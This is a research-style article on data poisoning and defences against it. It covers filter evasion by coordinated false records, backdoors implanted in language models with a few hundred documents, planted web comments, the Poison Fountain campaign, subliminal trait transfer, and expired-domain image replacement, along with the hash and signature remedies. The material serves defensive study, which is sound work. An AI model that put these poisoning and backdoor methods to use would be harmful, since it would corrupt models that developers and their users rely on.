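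Here μ_y is the average of all the records with label y, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. The nearest-neighbour filter ignores the centre and measures how isolated a record is:

s(x) = distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour

Koh and colleagues set k to 5, so a record scores low if at least five others lie close to it. The table describes all five filters.

| Filter | Records it removes |
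|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | Those far from the average record with the same label |
| Distance along the line between centres | Those far from their class average in the direction that separates the two classes |
| Training loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Distance from the main subspace | Those that don't follow the few patterns behind most of the variation in the data |
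| Nearest neighbours | Those whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away |

All five filters learn what is normal from the data they are filtering, including any false records.

### Older attacks and new ones

Koh and colleagues ran each attack against each filter separately and judged the attack by its result against the filter that limited it most. The table shows the trained model's error, the share of new records it classifies wrongly.

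| Dataset | Training records | Error on clean data | Error with 3% false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or not | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

The filters removed enough emails to have caught every false one. There were about 124 false emails, equal to 3% of the Enron data, and a filter that removes 5% of each class discards about 213. Many of the discarded emails must therefore have been genuine.

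Older attacks did much less damage. One that only flips labels raised the Enron error by two percentage points, even though the researchers used a single filter against it. Two others raised the error to about 10%, and only after the researchers had adapted them to stay within the filters' distance limits. This error is still over three times the original rate, so the filters did not fully stop them. But a developer who had tested the filters only against these older attacks would have badly underestimated the risk.

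The filter on distance to the class centre was essential, because without it an attacker could place false records arbitrarily far from the centre and change the model at will. The filters based on the line between class centres and on training loss each reduced the damage by a few points. The nearest-neighbour and subspace filters had almost no effect.

### Independent errors and coordinated records

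Outlier filters suit errors that arise independently. If a clerk mistypes one borrower's income, other records don't acquire the same mistake, so the faulty record usually has no close neighbours. An attacker can plan all the false records together. If they resemble one another, each has close neighbours, and the nearest-neighbour filter classifies them all as normal. The loss filter has a similar weakness. A model may fail to fit one odd record, but fitting a large group of similar ones reduces its total loss, and then none of the group has a high loss.

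A small group of false records can't get past the class-centre filter in this way, because 3% of the records barely move the centre. But the filter, like a range check, accepts any record within its limits, and false records can stay within those limits while all pulling the model in the same direction.

Faulty records move an average much further when they all lie in the same direction from the centre. Suppose a lender has 10,000 honest loan records and 300 faulty ones, and each faulty record lies at the same permitted distance r from the centre. If the faults are accidents in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the average of the batch moves by about √300/10,300 × r, or 0.0017r. If someone has placed all 300 in the same direction, the average moves by 300/10,300 × r, or 0.029r, which is about 17 times as far. A filter that scores records by their distance from the original centre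 gives the faulty records the same score in both cases. Training a model is more complicated than taking an average, but it also adds up the effects of many records.

Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated filter of the same kind would solve the problem. Even a perfect description of honest records would not prevent someone from adding plausible records that together skew the data. They also proved that, for common linear models, false records can be grouped together without becoming less harmful.

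False records making up 3% of the data could add 21 percentage points of error because training doesn't directly minimise the number of mistakes. If it did, someone who controlled 3% of the records could add at most about 3.1 points of error on the training data. Minimising mistakes directly is usually too hard to compute, so training instead minimises a penalty that keeps growing the further a model's answer is from the label. A few records with very large penalties can then outweigh many honest ones. Regularization, a standard technique that limits how strongly a model responds to any single record, tended to increase the damage because it left the model less able to fit the honest and false records at the same time.

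The backdoor that Khan and Abusaqer tested was also a coordinated pattern, since all the altered images had the same white square and the same label. Random label flips had barely affected their random forest, yet when they altered only 5% of the digit images, the backdoor worked on every test image with the square. A model that tolerates accidental errors can therefore still learn a coordinated pattern. A drop in ordinary accuracy was sometimes a warning sign, though, since one model lost 3.3 points on the clothing images when a fifth of them carried the backdoor.

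### What the attackers knew

Koh and colleagues assumed that the attackers knew the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test data used to measure the error. Few real attackers know all this, although someone who wants particular cases misclassified does know which cases those are. As in other white-box tests, the aim was to measure the worst case.

When the defender used a different training method from the one the attackers expected, the attacks still worked against every filter except the loss filter, which reduced the damage considerably. Keeping the training method secret can therefore help, but mainly if the developer uses that filter. Attackers did not need much computing power. The fastest attack raised the error on the Enron dataset to 17% in 27 seconds on two processor cores.

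The results also apply only to linear models, which classify a record by adding up its weighted features. Koh and colleagues did not know whether their attacks would work on neural networks, where the outcome can depend on the random numbers used to start training. They assumed that nobody reads the data, but their false emails were lists of word counts that might not match any grammatical message, so a person might have rejected some that every filter accepted.

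The filters succeed on the handwritten digits. Earlier work by the same three researchers proved that the two distance filters protect a linear model on this dataset when the share of false records is small. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a filter's success against known attacks, but it covers only that dataset, model and share. When the share was 30%, an attack in the same work raised the error by 39 points.

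### Clean-label attacks on neural networks

Much of the later research is about targeted attacks, which aim to make a model misclassify one particular image while it works normally on everything else. Many of these are clean-label attacks, which leave every label correct.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that often only a few of the altered images make an attack succeed. In one attack on a network trained from scratch, about 8% of the 500 altered images were responsible for its success. A loss filter removed many unaltered images and missed the harmful ones, because the harmful ones did not have the highest loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reported a similar result for a language model, where discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half at random.

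Yang and colleagues proposed a different filter, EPIC. At intervals during training, it calculates how each image would change the model and drops images whose effect is unlike that of any other in their class. Han and colleagues retested EPIC in 2026 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. When they trained networks from scratch, EPIC discarded about 40% of the images but, on average, fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned ones, whereas deleting the same share at random would have removed about 200. Even so, the attack's success rate fell from 75–100% to 5–10%. This drop fits the finding that only a few of the poisoned images matter, although losing so much training data may also have disrupted the attack.

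### Comparing images with verified examples

In the main CIFAR-10 tests of SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, the 22 verified images were two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A neural network trained on a different image collection turns every image into a list of numbers, which are used to measure how similar two images are. For each unverified image, SAGE takes a weighted average over the 22 verified ones, counting a poisoned image as 1 and a clean one as 0 and giving the most similar images the most weight. It removes the unverified image if the average is at least 0.5.

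A nearest-neighbour filter treats a group of similar poisoned images as normal because they resemble one another. SAGE uses that resemblance to detect them, so once one image in the group is verified as poisoned, it can be used to find the others.

| Attacks | Success without a defence | Success after SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 | 15–100% | 0–5% |
| One targeted attack on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes | 30% | 10% |
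| Four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10 | 90–94% | 13–46% |

SAGE was much weaker against backdoors, and on Tiny ImageNet it found only about half of the poisoned images. Still, one of the backdoors had a success rate of 27% with SAGE, compared with about 89% with two methods that look for unusual groups without verified examples. A third such method cut the success rates of all four backdoors to about 10% or less, but it did so by discarding so much data that the networks classified only 46 to 55% of ordinary images correctly.

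The choice of verified images mattered as well as their number. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean images when the researchers chose equal numbers of verified clean images from every class, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when they chose them at random. If a class has no verified clean images, there is no evidence that its other clean images are normal. A lender using a similar method should therefore verify some loans of every important kind, including rare ones.

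SAGE also requires at least one confirmed poisoned example, which a developer may not have before discovering an attack. *SCR* (2026), a newer detector for backdoored images, needs only a small set of clean, labelled images. Han and colleagues did not test what happens when a poisoned image is included in SAGE's clean set.

They also did not test an adaptive attacker. They argue that an attacker would find it hard to plan around the expert's checks without knowing which images will be verified. However, they acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to one another, though this would probably make each one less effective. Keeping the verified set secret would not prevent that. Until someone measures this trade-off, SAGE's results are comparable to the filters' success against older attacks, before Koh and colleagues designed new ones.

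### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates can also mislead. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran one clean-label attack against 100 photos of planes. They tried to have each photo classified as each of the nine other classes, making eight attempts for each combination of photo and class. The average success rate was 79%, but few combinations were close to average. The attack succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17%.

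A developer can partly predict which images are vulnerable without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained many networks on clean data and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the planes that the networks classified most consistently and 94% of the time on those they classified least consistently. Some of this gap may be trivial, because networks trained on clean data already assigned the attacker's chosen label in about an eighth of the combinations across all ten classes. The researchers mention excluding those combinations only from a later analysis. The prediction also failed on Tiny ImageNet, which has far fewer training images per class.

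These differences affect how to read SAGE's results. Each of its success rates for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 comes from 20 attacks with different targets, so a rate of 5% means one success. An attacker who needs just one misclassification, no matter which, would choose an easy target, so testers should report results for the most vulnerable targets separately. Similarly, a lender could retrain its model several times on trusted data and note which applicants receive different decisions. A small number of false records could probably change those decisions most easily, so those applications deserve a manual review.

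### Defences tested against attackers who know them

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) still describes a distance filter, which removes outliers by their distance from other samples in the class the attacker targets. But some researchers have recently tested their defences against adaptive attackers, as Koh and colleagues recommended.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a small group of false records can change a model only if they reinforce one another, so they must have something in common that the attacker can't hide. It searches collections of captioned images for signs of this, such as a phrase that recurs in the captions of very different pictures. It ranks the image-caption pairs in several ways and removes those near the top of more than one ranking. It doesn't need a clean reference set, and the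 amount it removes depends on the data.

Across 19 combinations of attack and model, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the attack then worked at most 1% of the time. However, when Li and colleagues gave attackers complete knowledge of the method, TraceGuard missed some attacks. It also removed clean pairs from collections that contained no poison. Among clean pairs, unusual ones are the most likely to be removed, so a model may end up worse at rare cases.

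*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a defence that steers what the model learns from poisoned samples into a separate branch of the network during training. In one test, an adaptive attacker made poisoned images resemble clean ones in the network's internal representation, and the defence reduced the backdoor's success rate from 81% to 2%.

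That attack was not very stealthy, though. The network classified only 76% of ordinary images correctly without the defence, compared with 90% with it, so a developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably have noticed a problem. The defence withstood one attempt to imitate clean data, but an attack that kept ordinary accuracy high would be a harder test.

### Testing each supplier's records together

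Information about where records came from can reveal coordination that isn't apparent from their contents. The 2008 paper that introduced the term "data sanitization" to machine learning used each record's arrival time, on the assumption that an attack would be confined to short periods. Koh and colleagues describe another method from 2008, Reject on Negative Impact. It trains one model on trusted records and another on those records plus a new one, and rejects the new record if the two models differ too much.

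Testing records one at a time, like scoring them one at a time, can miss coordinated records. If a broker adds 300 coordinated loans to a batch of 10,000, each may change the model too little to fail the test. For each broker, a lender could instead train a second model without that broker's loans and compare its predictions with the original model's on loans the lender has verified against bank statements. With 40 brokers, this would take 40 extra training runs, which is practical for a small model.

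The lender could first check bank statements for loans from brokers with large differences. A large difference would not prove fraud, since an honest broker may serve unusual customers. Someone who could register as several brokers could still divide the false loans among them, so the lender would also have to verify its brokers' identities.

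## A few hundred harmful documents in a very large text collection

A lender can compare brokers because its loan records show who supplied them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from free text, much of it from web pages whose authors may be anonymous. A web page has no age column or list of allowed labels to check. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a collection that can contain hundreds of billions of tokens or more, far too many for people to read.

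### How developers filter web text

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They extract the main text from each page and pass it through a series of filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026) and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026) ran harmful or false text through public versions of these filters. The table describes the main kinds of filter.

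| Filter | What it does | What it is meant to remove | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Rejects pages from listed web addresses | Known spam sites | False text on a site that nobody has listed |
| Language detection | Estimates how likely a page is to be in English | Pages in other languages | False statements in English |
| Rules on form | Test length, repetition, symbols and punctuation | Menus, error messages and lists of links | A false article in ordinary paragraphs |
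| Quality classifier | Scores a page with a small model trained on examples of good and bad text | Badly written or empty pages | A well-written false article |
| Duplicate removal | Keeps one of several nearly identical pages | Copies of the same press release | The same false claim in different words |

Like a list of allowed values, these filters check the form of a text rather than its truth, and they can accept text that means nothing. Zhang and colleagues generated meaningless pages by stringing together words that often follow one another in real writing. The filters for FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web text, kept 91.9% of these pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop and 16.4% when it did not.

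### Implanting a behaviour with 250 documents

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 long documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of harmful documents matters more than their percentage of the text. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

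The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained a passage of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They intended to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

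The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the model's writing had noticeably broken down. With 250 documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Larger models trained on more text, so the poisoned share of the training data was over 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

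| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

One possible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the extra clean text. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in two other behaviours, switching from English to German after a trigger and complying with harmful requests. The researchers implanted the second behaviour during fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training on selected examples. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

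These experiments show that a developer can't assume a tiny percentage of poisoned text is harmless, though they don't show that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model or a more complicated behaviour.

### Too few documents to cause drift

A drift check would have to detect a change of 0.0000016 in the largest model's training data. The default threshold in BigQuery's drift check is 0.3, more than 180,000 times as large.

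As with the loans, chance variation rules out a much stricter threshold. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents, and 1% of clean documents contain a string of random characters. The developer would expect about 2.6 million such documents, with a standard deviation of about 1,600, and so could not detect another 250 from the count. Real collections vary even more, because websites change from one month to the next.

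A developer who knew the trigger phrase could expose the attack by counting it, since the count would jump from zero to 250. But the developer doesn't know which phrase to count, and new product names, usernames and slang cause similar jumps in every new collection. The lender had the same problem with subgroups of borrowers, and there are far more possible phrases than subgroups.

Reading a sample would be no better. A random sample of 10,000 of the 260 million documents would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 250 harmful ones. Reviewers would have to read about 720,000 documents to have a 50% chance of finding at least one.

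### Gibberish, comments and rewriting

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether filters would have removed them. Gibberish should be fairly easy to remove, because a filter that rejects high-perplexity text would catch long strings of random tokens. But Zhang and colleagues note that published pipelines leave this filter out.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up in a training collection. To avoid harming real sites, they took archived pages, replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, and applied the filters used for Dolma 3, a public training collection. The table applies their survival rates to a million pages.

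| Stage | Pages remaining |
|---|---|
| All pages | 1,000,000 |
| Pages with comments | 34,000 |
| Comment still present after text extraction | 24,400 |
| Page passes the blocklist and rules on form | 7,000 |
| Page passes language detection | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 1,300 |

The filters removed about 95% of the pages that still contained a planted comment. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate (7.2%, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments). The filters assess each page as a whole and did not detect the planted comments themselves, so whether a comment survives depends mainly on the text around it. Removing duplicates made no difference.

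At the overall rate of 0.13%, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the collection, and most of those pages would have no comment section. The real number may be higher because the estimate doesn't account for hidden spam protection on some sites. Filtering makes the attack more work, but automated posting could offset much of that. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before filtering, or treat pages that anyone can post on as riskier. Both are security checks because they depend on who could have written the text.

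Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in clearer prose. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the trigger and the garbled answer both survived rewriting in only 1.2% of documents. Claims that one company was better than its rival survived in 65.3%, since a faithful rewrite preserves a claim's meaning whether or not the claim is true.

Detectors that look for unusual text also often miss poisoned examples that are fluently written. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three such detectors, along with a language model that judged the quality of each example. The poisoned examples made up 2% of the original mixture and resembled ordinary questions and answers on the same subject. Most versions of the detectors found none of the poisoned examples.

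### Whether later training removes the behaviour

After pretraining, developers train a model further on more carefully selected examples. Weak filters would matter less if this later training erased what a few bad documents had taught the model. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test the full series of later stages a commercial model goes through.

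Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the chosen company in 52.5% of comparisons. When poisoned text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, this rose to 63.7%. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean conversations lowered it to 53.6%, about two points above a clean model with the same fine-tuning. In these tests, the larger models lost more of the implanted preference than the smaller ones.

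Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a backdoor. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that a model operating a computer would take a harmful action when it encountered a trigger. They then trained the model on clean data in three further stages. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, a model with 600 million parameters still took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts, and one with 4 billion did so on 93%. Tests of ordinary ability showed no sign of the backdoor.

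That attack used about 500,000 documents, so it doesn't show that a backdoor from 250 documents would survive the same training. In a single training run where Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the less effective trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a backdoor implanted during fine-tuning succeeded more than 90% of the time, but later clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated it.

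These experiments implanted different behaviours at different stages, so their results don't contradict one another. But a developer who doesn't know what someone has implanted can't tell which result applies, so they shouldn't rely on later training to remove it.

### Fluent medical misinformation

False medical advice can be as well written as accurate advice, and it needs no trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. They attacked some medical concepts and kept others as controls.

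According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to elicit them, but the models' results on standard language benchmarks did not change. This is unsurprising, because a benchmark can reveal a false claim a model has learned only if one of its questions depends on that claim. To find the damage, a developer would have to ask the models about the affected treatments.

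The filters described above would be unlikely to reject such text, because changing the recommended dose in a sentence leaves almost every word the same.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what the model writes against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. If the model recommends a drug for a disease and the graph doesn't link the two, the check flags the answer. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers and had an F1 score of 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

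This check is the medical equivalent of comparing loan labels with bank statements. It is useful only for subjects with a reliable database, and a new treatment missing from the graph would look like an error.

The check also examines answers, so the false text stays in the training data. Applying it to the training text would be harder because false passages are so rare there. Suppose a million medical passages include 100 false ones, and the check catches 92 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the accurate passages. Reviewers would have to work through about 20,000 false alarms. It would take less work to start with medical claims from sources that anyone can edit. Alber and colleagues found that most mentions of the medical concepts in The Pile came from PubMed, a database of medical research, so a developer could examine the remaining sources separately.

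### Poison Fountain

Some people are already trying to put false text into training data. In January 2026, the press reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign against AI companies. According to Futurism, it asks website owners to hide links to faulty data in their pages so that crawlers, the programs that collect training data, will pick it up. Poison Fountain generates new text and code for every request.

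Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026 and checked a sample of 322 by hand. About two-thirds contained at least one error, such as a made-up fact, a misused function or faulty logic. One program wrote an empty value when there was data to save and tried to save the data when there was none. A sports report described a game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist.

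The code has valid syntax, so it passes a format check. Zhang and colleagues ran the output and similar genuine material through four public pipelines.

| Pipeline | Poison Fountain output that passed | Genuine material that passed |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% of files from GitHub, a code-sharing site |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 55.3% of technical documentation |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 0.3% of technical documentation |
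| DCLM (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% of technical documentation |

The FineWeb and DCLM filters rejected most of the false text, but they rejected a similar or larger share of the genuine documentation. Most rejections of the false text came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which technical writing often breaks. Filtering hardly changed the error rate for code. Of the sampled programs, 66.5% were faulty before filtering, compared with 65.2% of those that passed.

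A perplexity filter, which should help against gibberish, would favour Poison Fountain's text over ordinary web text, because the Poison Fountain text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb. Language-model reviewers did not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the human reviewers themselves.

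Some of Poison Fountain's output has reached Common Crawl, a source of training data, which stored 14 different documents from the tool's own address in the first half of 2026. All ten that contained code passed StarCoder2's filters, but StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, so someone would have to upload the programs there first. Zhang and colleagues did find one page in the released FineWeb collection from a different tool, Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages.

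Nobody in the study trained a model on Poison Fountain's output, so its effect is unknown. The 250-document result doesn't settle the question, because those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next. These errors may partly cancel out, like accidental errors in random directions, and honest programmers' code contains mistakes too. Fourteen documents are very few, though a large enough volume could still make a model worse at programming.

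Developers can block the service's address, but website owners can pass its output to crawlers through their own sites, where a blocklist would miss it. Removing duplicates doesn't help much either, because the service writes something new each time. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for public announcements of such addresses and verifying what the remaining code does. For example, a developer could run a program in isolation and compare its results with known correct ones. This would have exposed the program that saved an empty value, though many code files can't run on their own.

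### Traits that pass through harmless data

A dataset can sometimes change a model's behaviour even if a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any statement in it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "student" model picks up a trait from data that a "teacher" model generated, although the data never mention the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that is instructed to be obsessed with cats and then asked to continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on these numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with different starting weights (the values of a model's parameters before training), and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in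 *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found a much weaker effect between models that did not share starting weights, training data or architecture. Among the students that clearly acquired the preference in one set of tests, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and less than one point when their starting weights and the order of their training data differed. They also produced the effect without LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little computing power and that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* identifies as the cause. Paraphrasing can destroy the signal in number sequences, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a related attack that still worked against all 11 data-level defences they tested, including paraphrasing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*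 (2026) reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer of traits without harming the student's performance on its task. Developers who train on generated data should still record which model produced them and what instructions it had, because this information may be impossible to recover from the data.

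## Web datasets that change after they are listed, and the use of hashes

A record of where data came from can become out of date, because the content at a web address can change. Many large image datasets contain no images, only a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each. Every developer who uses the list has to download the images again. Maintainers publish lists because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy. LAION-5B, from the nonprofit research organisation LAION, originally had 5.8 billion entries, and the images would take up several hundred terabytes. (A terabyte is a thousand gigabytes.)

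However carefully the maintainers filtered the images when they compiled the list, they checked only the files they downloaded at the time. A developer who downloads from the same addresses years later may get different files.

### Buying an expired address

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, how an outsider could exploit the fact that web datasets can change after they are listed. Website owners rent their domain names for limited periods. If an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the domain and choose which files to serve from its old addresses. The new owner can't change the captions, because they are part of the list.

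The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and priced the expired ones that were for sale. For $60, someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. The table shows what a budget of $1,000 could have bought in five of the datasets. (PubFig and VGG Face are lists of photos of famous people.)

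| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images someone could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |

Older lists generally have more expired domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had expired before its release.

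To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six domains from each one, recorded the requests, and returned an error message instead of images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious domain owner could have tampered with.

Replacing even a tiny share of the images can be enough for an attack. The researchers trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and leaving the captions unchanged. They chose images from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the researchers intended in 60% of attempts. In a second test, a filter for explicit content wrongly flagged a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

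Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already done this by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now delivered different images. They found one, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. Nobody appears to have attacked those two datasets in this way before the search, which did not cover other datasets or later years.

Ordinary quality checks would probably miss a replaced image. It can have a valid format, a normal size and a plausible subject, and 1,000 replaced images among 408 million are far too few to trigger a drift check. A developer who looked at the image would have no original to compare it with.

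### Storing a hash with each address

The remedy is a cryptographic hash, which official guidance also recommends. It works as follows:

1. When the maintainer first downloads an image, a program calculates the file's hash, h.
2. The maintainer publishes h in the list, next to the address and caption.
3. When a developer later downloads the file at that address, x′, the developer's software calculates its hash, H(x′), before resizing or converting the image.
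4. The software keeps the image if H(x′) = h and discards it otherwise.

Someone who buys an expired domain can change the file hosted there but not the hash in the dataset's list, so the new file's hash won't match the listed one. Because only the original file passes, the check detects accidental changes and attacks equally well, and nobody has to define what a suspicious image looks like.

Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, now come with hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the free program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. However, three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

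Published hashes help only if someone checks them. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already included hashes, but when the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset could check them. The *img2dataset* documentation on PyPI recommends the check to users who want to be "extra safe". The check is off by default, so a developer who runs the program with its standard settings will accept replaced images even if the list contains the right hashes.

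### Checksums, hashes and signatures

Checksums are simpler codes that networks and storage devices use to detect errors. A common one, CRC-32, turns any amount of data into a 32-bit number, so a randomly garbled file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of producing the same number as the original. But someone can easily construct a different file with the same CRC-32 on purpose.

The first security standard for Wi-Fi, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), shows what can happen when engineers use a check for accidents as a security check. WEP was meant to stop people from reading or altering wireless messages. It added a CRC-32 checksum to each message and encrypted both. In 2001, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, showed that someone without the key could still alter a message and make the checksum match. The weakness comes from a property of the checksum, c:

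c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y)

Here x is the message, and y is a string of bits with a 1 at every position the attacker wants to change. x ⊕ y is the message with the bits at those positions flipped. According to the formula, the checksum of the altered message is the old checksum with its bits flipped wherever c(y) has a 1. The attacker chose y and can calculate c(y), so they know which bits of the checksum to flip without knowing the message. WEP's encryption let them flip those bits while the message was still encrypted. The receiver would decrypt it and find a correct checksum.

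CRC-32 was designed to catch accidental errors, and it would have caught almost any caused by random interference with the radio signal. But WEP's designers used it to protect against people who could calculate in advance how altering a message would change its checksum.

A stronger function would not have stopped another attack that Borisov and colleagues describe, in which the attacker writes a new message and calculates a checksum for it. Any function that works without a secret key allows this, including a cryptographic hash. Borisov and colleagues recommended a message authentication code, which requires a key.

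An intruder who can change both an image and its listed hash can replace the image without failing the hash check. A digital signature on the list of hashes guards against this, because developers can check it with the maintainer's public key, which cannot be used to forge signatures. A message authentication code would not suit a public dataset, because everyone who checked it would need the secret key and could then forge new codes.

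| Tool | Random damage | A file someone has replaced | A file and code someone has replaced together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum, such as CRC-32 | Almost always detected | Missed if they made the new file match | Missed |
| Cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256 | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Digital signature | Detected | Detected | Detected, unless they have the secret key |

A valid signature also shows whose key was used to sign the file. That helps only if the developer got the public key from a trusted source, because an intruder could otherwise supply their own key.

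The choice of hash function also matters. The documentation for img2dataset gives an example that uses MD5, an older hash function. Since 2004, researchers have known how to create two different files with the same MD5 hash. Someone who owned a website before the maintainer listed it could prepare a harmless image and a harmful one with the same hash, then swap them after the listing. This wouldn't help someone who buys an expired domain, because they would have to match an existing hash, which is much harder. Carlini and colleagues recommended SHA-256, for which nobody has found a way to create two files with the same hash.

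### Harmless changes also break a hash

A hash changes completely if even one bit of a file changes, so it can't distinguish a replaced image from one that a website has resized or compressed. Carlini and colleagues compared the original Conceptual Captions files, downloaded in 2018, with the files at the same addresses in 2023.

| Images in Conceptual Captions | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original download | 3.3 million |
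| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and identical to the original | 1.1 million |
| Still online but changed | 1.8 million |

A developer who rejected every image whose hash didn't match would have discarded 62% of the images that were still online. Nearly all of these were probably harmless. If someone had replaced 1,000 images, those images would have made up only one in 1,800 of the mismatches, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering. The losses may also be uneven, because a website that recompresses its images is likely to do so for all of them. The remaining dataset could then lack whole types of image.

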